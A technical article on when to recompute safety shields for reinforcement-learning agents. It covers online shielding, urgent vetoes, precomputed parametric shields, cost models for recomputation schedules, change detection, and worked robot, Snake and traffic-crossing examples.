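*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids computing a shield for the whole environment. The method suits an agent that makes decisions only at certain points, such as a robot that chooses a direction at the end of each corridor. When it enters a corridor, the program starts calculating the risk of each direction the robot could take at the far end.

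Other robots may move in the meantime, so for each direction the program builds a small MDP that covers every position the others could reach by the time the robot arrives, and everything that could happen in the next h steps. It then finds the lowest achievable probability of a collision and blocks the directions that are too risky. If another robot chooses its route while the first is still in the corridor, the program can update the results quickly, because it only has to change the starting state and can reuse the values it has already computed.

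This method assumes a model of how the other robots behave. If the program learned that model from visit counts, it could use the latest counts for each calculation. The shield at a junction would then be out of date only by the time the robot spent in the corridor. However, the method needs a new calculation for every decision, even in situations the robot has met many times before.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports computing times for a two-player version of the game Snake, based on 200 calculations for each setting. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. With a horizon of 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Near a horizon of 30, the average was more than ten seconds. Computing an earlier shield for a similar game in advance for every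 state took about six hours with a horizon of 10.

In Snake, the computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long a single calculation can take. The agent may therefore reach the next junction before the result is ready, so they recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. The method also helps little where the agent must make a decision at every step, because that leaves almost no time to compute in advance.

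### Urgent restrictions

A new shield that allows more actions can usually wait for a full synthesis and a safe moment to switch. In the running example, waiting 2,000 steps to gain an action reduced the reward by 38. Now suppose the old shield allows an action whose risk has risen from 0.05 to 0.15. If the agent takes that action on all 200 visits during those 2,000 steps, the expected number of unsafe outcomes is 30 instead of 10.

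A robust shield in an unchanging environment seldom needs an urgent restriction. For other shields, and for any shield after the environment changes, the program can use a quick veto. When a test such as CUSUM fires, the program immediately removes the suspect action from the table in force, then requests a full synthesis.

The veto may remove the last allowed action in a state. Suppose the vetoed action has a risk of 0.15 and the only alternative, which the shield already blocks, has a risk of 0.40. Forcing the agent to take the alternative would be riskier than allowing the vetoed action. The veto therefore needs a fallback, such as stopping the agent, if that is safe, or allowing the least risky action even if it was vetoed. Könighofer and colleagues' standard rule always allows at least one action. It multiplies each action's risk by a number between 0 and 1 and allows the action if the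 result is no higher than the lowest risk available. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a lowest risk of 0.15, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 0.30.

A veto also doesn't block the actions that lead to the dangerous state. In the earlier example, an action led to a junction half the time. If the lowest risk at the junction rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the risk of that action rises from 0.025 to 0.15, above the threshold of 0.10. Until the full synthesis accounts for this, the agent may keep returning to the junction, where every option now has a risk of at least 0.30.

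Background synthesis can accidentally undo a veto. If the program took its snapshot before the alarm, the new shield may allow the suspect action again. The program should therefore record when it issued each veto and reapply any issued after the snapshot.

A false veto loses the agent about 40 in reward if a closer check of the data clears the action within 2,000 steps, compared with 16,112 for a false restart, which discards good data. The test for a veto can therefore be more sensitive than the test for a restart, for example with a CUSUM threshold of 30 instead of 60.

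### When a synthesis fails

If a synthesis runs out of time or memory, or its result fails the check, the program should keep the old shield and any vetoes in force and try again with the newest data. If the synthesis failed because the model was too large, another attempt with the same settings will probably fail too. The engineer can allow more time or give the program a coarser, more conservative model.

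The program shouldn't use an unfinished result. The probability of staying safe can only fall as the horizon grows, so a calculation that stops after 60 of 100 steps misses any danger beyond step 60. The resulting shield may allow actions that the full calculation would block, like the short-horizon shields in crossroads.

Switching the shield off is also dangerous, because the agent may have learned to depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues trained Snake players with and without a shield, then had each play 1,000 games. With a shield, both won just over 900. Without one, the player trained unshielded won 870 games, while the player trained under a shield won 698. Penalizing the shield-trained player during training for actions the shield blocked raised its wins without a shield to 776 at best.

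If the environment has changed and the old shield is no longer safe, the agent needs a simpler fallback. Könighofer and colleagues mention the simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, verified controller takes over before the system leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. For a vehicle, this might mean braking to a halt. The engineer has to verify the simple controller for the changed conditions too, since weak brakes affect both it and the shield.

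### Shields prepared in advance

If the engineer can foresee the possible changes, they can do much of the computation before the agent starts. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Each new obstacle changes the safety specification but not the equations of motion. The shield has to keep the robot safe against every disturbance within known limits, so it uses no probabilities or risk threshold.

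Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each cell that might be blocked. When the robot sees several blocked cells, the program combines the shields for those cells by allowing only the actions that all of them allow. Computing a separate shield for every combination of blocked cells would take 2⁴⁰⁰ syntheses even on their coarsest grid, where the area around the robot has 400 cells.

This can leave a state with no allowed action, just as a veto can. Suppose state e has two actions, one leading to f and the other to g. If the first shield allows only the move to f and the second allows only the move to g, they have no allowed action in common. The program then treats e as unsafe, removes every action that could lead there, and repeats this until each remaining state has an allowed action. The calculation is shorter than a new synthesis because the separate shields have already ruled out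 many actions.

The preparation took about three minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. While the robot was moving, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. In tests on 70 random navigation problems, updating the shield was up to five times as fast as computing each one from scratch. But each step in the robot's model lasts only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield.

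Corsi and colleagues also show how to switch shields without waiting for an episode to end. At first, the program treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, so the shield must keep the robot safe within the visible area indefinitely. After each move, the program computes a shield for the new view. If the new shield can keep the robot safe starting from its current position, the program switches to it. Otherwise, the program keeps the old shield and tries again after the next move. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action if the obstacles don't move, though in their simulations it sometimes got stuck.

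A program with a learned shield could use the same test and switch only in a state where the new shield has an action that meets the risk threshold. As in Corsi and colleagues' proof, this is safe only while the old shield remains sound. After a change in the environment, waiting for a suitable state could keep a dangerous shield in force. The wait therefore needs a limit, after which the fallback takes over.

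Combining shields is harder when they allow some risk. If an action has a 5% risk of breaking each of two safety rules, its risk of breaking at least one can be as high as 10%. The risk can be even higher if the safest way to continue under one rule differs from the safest way under the other. Shields computed separately for each rule would therefore need stricter thresholds, and the program would still have to calculate the combined risk before relying on them.

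## Which schedule suits which system?

The choice of schedule depends mainly on how fast an old shield loses reward and how much computation a new one takes. The scheduling model below combines the two. It is a simplification made for this comparison, not a published result.

### A cost model for steady drift

Suppose each synthesis costs C, in the same units as reward, and the environment drifts steadily. A shield that is s steps old then loses a·s in reward at each step, where a measures how quickly the drift makes it worse. If the program computes a new shield every L steps, staleness averages L/2, so

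average cost per step = C/L + aL/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

L = √(2C/a)

With C = 100 and a = 0.0002, the best interval is 1,000 steps, and the total cost is 0.2 per step. An interval of 500 or 2,000 steps raises the cost only to 0.25. An engineer who misjudges a by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of the drift is enough.

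If the program takes d steps to compute the shield in the background, every shield is d steps older than it would otherwise be. This adds a·d to the cost per step whatever the interval, so the best interval stays the same unless it is shorter than d.

The formula also covers sudden changes at random times. Suppose a change occurs every 50,000 steps on average, and the old shield loses 10 in reward per step until the program replaces it. The wait for the next shield averages L/2, so a is 10/50,000 = 0.0002 and the best interval is again 1,000 steps. The average loss per change is 5,000. An alarm that fires after 85 steps would reduce that loss to 850, if the program could estimate the new probabilities at once. Fixed intervals therefore handle slow drift reasonably well but sudden changes poorly.

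### A cost model for a fixed environment

In a fixed environment, an old shield loses reward only because its intervals are wider than they need to be. Hoeffding's half-width is b/√n, where b is a constant. If the snapshot contains n trials and the agent has since made s more, the half-width is too large by

b/√n − b/√(n+s) ≈ b·s / (2 · n^(3/2))

If the lost reward is proportional to this excess, then a is proportional to n^(−3/2). The best interval is proportional to 1/√a, so it grows as n^(3/4).

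With C = 100 again and a = 200/n^(3/2), where time is counted in trials, the formula for the best interval simplifies to L = n^(3/4). At trial 10,000, a is 0.0002 and the best interval is 1,000 trials, as before. At trial 160,000, the best interval is 8,000 trials, so it grows eightfold while n grows sixteenfold. Under the doubling rule, the interval would also grow sixteenfold, while a fixed interval would stay the same.

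The costs between trials 1,000 and 100,000 are approximately:

| Schedule | Syntheses | Cost of syntheses | Lost reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 trials | 99 | 9,900 | 6,200 | 16,100 |
| Intervals of n^(3/4) | 51 | 5,100 | 4,800 | 9,900 |
| Doubling | 7 | 700 | 43,000 | 43,700 |

Doubling does badly here because the cost of synthesis is low. If each synthesis cost 10,000 instead of 100, doubling would total about 113,000, against 515,000 for the n^(3/4) schedule and 996,000 for the fixed interval. But the formula would then give intervals ten times as long, and with those the n^(3/4) schedule would have about the same total cost as doubling.

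*Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) draws a similar distinction for policies. It explains that switching often at first and rarely later works well when the losses follow a fixed distribution, because the early data soon give a good estimate of that distribution. When the losses keep changing, an agent seems to need many more switches.

### Where the model fails

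The largest error comes from treating reward as improving a little with every trial, when a shield either allows an action or blocks it. In the running example, delaying recomputation loses no reward before trial 1,060 and 15.2 per trial afterwards. The smooth loss is realistic only as an average over many actions that become admissible at different, evenly spread half-widths. If ten actions all became admissible around trial 1,060, the loss would jump to 152 per trial. A test for changed verdicts would detect this change, but a schedule based on n^(3/4) would not.

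The model also uses a single count n, while a real system has one for each state-action pair. A blocked action may gain ten trials while its neighbours gain thousands, so their best recomputation intervals differ widely. Any single schedule is a compromise between pairs unless the program can identify which ones matter.

Reward and accidents need separate treatment. The drift formula may give an interval of 1,000 steps when the safety margin lasts only 100, as in the earlier example. The engineer should then use the 100-step interval, because no saving in computation justifies a shield that exceeds its risk threshold.

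Finally, C should include both computing time and the reward lost while the agent adapts its policy to a new shield. An engineer who counts only computing time will choose intervals that are too short. *To Switch or Not to Switch?* (2024) treats a related problem, in which an agent may replace its old policy for its last episode. The paper defines a new policy's net value as its expected return minus the cost of switching to it, and shows that the policy with the highest return need not have the highest net value. Similarly, the program may do better to leave a finished shield unused if it would change little and come late in the run.

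### What experiments with policies found

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning*, compared several switching rules on the same tasks. These rules determine when to replace a policy, not a shield. The agent acts on a frozen copy of a neural network while the original keeps training, and the rule determines when to update the copy.

The tasks were a simulation of sepsis treatment in intensive care, 56 Atari games and six simulated robots that learn to move. Xu and colleagues ran each combination with three random seeds. They tested five rules:

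- update the copy every 1,000 steps;
- update it when the two networks would choose different actions in too many recent states;
- update it when the networks' internal features, the numbers in the last hidden layer, have become too dissimilar;
- update it when the visit count of some state-action pair reaches a power of two;
- update it when the smallest eigenvalue of an information matrix has doubled, a variant of the determinant rule described earlier.

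The table shows the factor by which each rule reduced the number of switches, compared with an agent that always used the newest policy. Each factor is an average over tasks, and a task counts as zero if the reward fell more than 20% short.

| Rule | Sepsis treatment | Atari games | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar features | 15,152 | 1,214 | 10,516 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 571 | 1,000 |
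| Eigenvalue doubled | 7,210 | 98 | 139 |
| Different actions | 64 | 154 | 133 |
| Visit count at a power of two | 1 | 76 | 10 |

The feature rule did best, and the fixed interval beat both theory-based rules except in the sepsis task. The fixed interval averaged 571 in the Atari games, which implies that it kept enough reward in about 32 of the 56. Xu and colleagues also scored the rules with other limits on lost reward. When they allowed no loss, the fixed interval scored highest in all three groups of tasks. They had tuned the thresholds of the feature and action rules, but say that a fixed interval of 1,000 steps worked well without fine tuning.

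The poor result for visit counts is weak evidence about doubling in a small model. The tasks have far too many states to count visits to each one, so the program grouped the states by a random projection and counted visits to the groups. The rule fires on the first visit to any pair, and in the sepsis task it fired at almost every step, probably because most pairs were new. The model behind a shield has a finite list of states, so first visits eventually run out. The sepsis task is also a weak test of reward, because even a random policy averages 13 out of a possible 15.

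A version of the feature rule for shields would take a lot of computation, because the program must synthesize a new shield before comparing it with the old one. The comparison could still help the program decide whether to start using the new shield.

Later work has mostly compared switching rules by their proven bounds. In *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023) list algorithms for finite models that switch a number of times that grows with log K, where K is the number of episodes, and one for which the number grows only with log log K. For a million episodes, these factors are about 14 and 2.6. The log log K algorithm's regret bound grows faster with the number of states and the episode length. For models whose states have features, Qiao and colleagues propose their own algorithm, which uses determinant doubling. They prove that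 its number of switches is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum needed for average regret to vanish.

Regret can also stay very low when switching is rare. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022) show that regret and the number of switches can both grow roughly logarithmically with run length if the best action in every state beats the second best by some minimum gap. But these bounds leave out constant factors, which Xu and colleagues suggest may matter a great deal in practice.

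For shields themselves, the closest evidence remains the comparison of fixed delays by Brorholt and colleagues.

### The schedules compared

The next table brings together the rules for a single action in the running example. It ignores synthesis time and counts shields up to trial 100,000. The staleness column gives the longest a shield can stay in force after its snapshot.

| Schedule | What it watches | Shields | Ceiling on staleness | Response to a change | Action admitted at trial |
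|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 500 trials | The clock | 200 | 500 trials | At the next snapshot | 1,500 |
| Intervals of n^(3/4), rounded up | Visit count | 71 | n^(3/4) trials, about 5,600 at trial 100,000 | Slower as the run goes on | 1,114 |
| Interval 20% narrower | Visit count | 25 | 56% of all earlier trials | Slower still | 1,654 |
| Doubling | Visit count | 17 | As many trials as all those before | Slowest of the count rules | 2,048 |
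| Changed verdict | Upper end of the interval | 1 | None | Only when the estimate crosses θ | 1,060 |
| CUSUM, threshold 60 | Recent outcomes | First shield plus one per alarm | None | About 85 trials for a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 | Never |

No rule does well in every column. The count rules use new evidence well, but they take longer to detect a change as the data grow. CUSUM detects changes quickly, but with it the shield never allows the action. The test for a changed verdict does so well only because the danger here is one step away. The entries for changes assume that the program discards outdated trials. If it doesn't, none of the first five rules responds well to a change.

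### A combined rule

The weaknesses in the table suggest using several tests together. The following rule is a proposal, and the figures given for it are calculations, not measurements. The program starts a synthesis when any of these conditions holds:

1. **Growth.** Some pair that matters for safety has gained at least k · n^(3/4) trials since the snapshot, where n is its count in the snapshot and k is a constant that rises with the cost of synthesis.
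2. **Maximum age.** The snapshot is M steps old.
3. **Alarm.** A change detector has fired, or the agent has met an unknown state or transition.

The schedule never starts a recomputation within d steps of the last snapshot, where d is the synthesis time, and it merges any requests that arrive in between. Without this minimum gap, a model with many pairs could meet the growth condition almost constantly. An engineer who wants to save computation can make the gap longer than d.

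In a fixed environment, M can be unlimited. Under drift, M should be the smaller of √(2C/a) and the time the safety margin lasts. If the margin lasts for less time than synthesis takes, the schedule can't solve the problem, and the engineer has to reserve a larger margin, simplify the model or slow the agent down.

Limiting the age of the shield is of little use unless the age of the data is limited too. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, point out that UCRL2 quickly deteriorates under drift because it averages over its whole history. They also show that using only the latest W observations can mislead an optimistic agent. The window may mix data from different stages of the drift, and in the resulting model some states can seem as much as W steps apart, even though they could be reached quickly from each other in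 every true model during that period. Their algorithm therefore widens the confidence sets beyond what sampling error requires. A second version tunes itself without knowing the total amount of drift.

A robust shield needs wider intervals too, for a simpler reason. Suppose the agent tries an action at every step and its risk drifts by at most v per step. The average trial in a window of W is W/2 steps old, so the estimate can be wrong by b/√W from sampling and by vW/2 from drift. The sum is smallest at

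W = (b/v)^(2/3)

With v = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, b is 1.63 and the best window is about 13,800 trials. Sampling then accounts for 0.014 of the half-width and drift for 0.007. A shield that used only the sampling part would be too lenient. A longer window wouldn't help, because drift would add more error than the extra data removed.

For the alarm, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give a limit on how fast any detector can be. Let δ be the accepted probability of a false alarm. When δ is small and there are plenty of data from before the change, the expected delay is at least about

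ln(1/δ) / KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the new outcome probabilities are from the old. For a rise in risk from 0.05 to 0.15, KL is 0.070, so with δ = 0.01 the delay is at least about 66 trials. For a rise from 0.05 to 0.08 it is about 570. No choice of detector avoids this, and small changes have to be left to the maximum age.

Alami and colleagues use their detector to restart UCRL2. For a fixed number of changes, the main term of their regret bound grows with the square root of the run length, up to a logarithmic factor, while the bound for scheduled restarts grows with the two-thirds power of the run length. Their program also doesn't need the number of changes as an input. They report that it outperformed earlier methods in simulated environments. As with scheduled restarts, the argument relies on an optimistic agent, so it doesn't apply to a robust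 shield.

### A fixed simulator task

In a simulator like those of Brorholt and colleagues, the probabilities never change, the agent can wait during synthesis, and accidents do no real harm. The program therefore needs only the growth condition, not a maximum age or a drift alarm. The main decision is when to compute the first shield from data.

The experiments suggest not recomputing the shield too early. In antlion, short delays led to poor final policies. The estimated probabilities also changed most at the first update, which favours intervals that grow. Suppose the program first updates the shield at episode 1,000, waits another 1,000 episodes, and then lengthens the interval in proportion to the three-quarter power of the episode number. The updates fall at episodes 1,000, 2,000, 3,682 and 6,340. A run of 10,000 episodes then needs five syntheses, including the initial shield, instead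 of the ten under the default delay. The policy also has 3,660 episodes to adapt to the last shield before the final evaluation, instead of 1,000.

This schedule might still be wrong for a particular task, since a shorter delay worked best in the sinkholes task. The engineer can try several first intervals in repeated simulator runs and keep the best, provided the comparison counts violations during training as well as the final reward.

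Making the first update earlier would be safer for an agent learning in the real world, where accidents matter, though the agent may then settle on a worse route.

### A traffic controller whose demand shifts

The crossing in Pranger and colleagues' study is nearly the opposite case. The old shield stayed in use for 500 steps after demand shifted, though synthesizing a new one took less than one simulation step. The drift formula would therefore give a much shorter interval, and the real limit is how quickly the program can learn the new demand.

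For that, it can watch the share of cars arriving on each road. Arrivals are a better signal than queue lengths, which also depend on the lights. If the four roads carried equal traffic before the shift, the busy road's share rose from 25% to 65%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.354. Even with a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the limit of Alami and colleagues is only about 39 cars, which take about 26 seconds to arrive at the simulated rate of 1.5 cars per second.

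The program can then discard the older arrivals and wait until about 100 cars have come since the shift, which takes 67 seconds. By then the standard error of the new share is about five percentage points. That is too few cars to estimate each transition separately, but the program could rebuild the model from the new arrival rates, much as Pranger and colleagues derived their initial model from the known traffic density and the timing of the lights. The new shield would take effect a little over a minute after the shift instead of 500 seconds.

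A minimum gap of 40 seconds between rebuilds, one full cycle of the lights, would keep the shield from changing mid-cycle. It also leaves time for a larger model, since synthesis with queues capped at 30 cars took 15.5 seconds. A queue that exceeds its cap would count as an alarm, so the model could grow once the minimum gap has passed instead of at the next scheduled rebuild. A maximum shield age of 500 seconds, the interval in the original experiment, would catch gradual changes in demand that are too small to set off the detector. The combined rule would compute at least as many shields as the fixed schedule, but it would respond faster.

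Discarding data does little harm at this crossing, where new cars keep arriving. If the shield also had to limit the risk of collisions, the program should keep the old safety data unless the outcomes had changed. A shift in demand would then reset the estimated arrival rates but not safety estimates such as the chance that a driver runs a red light.
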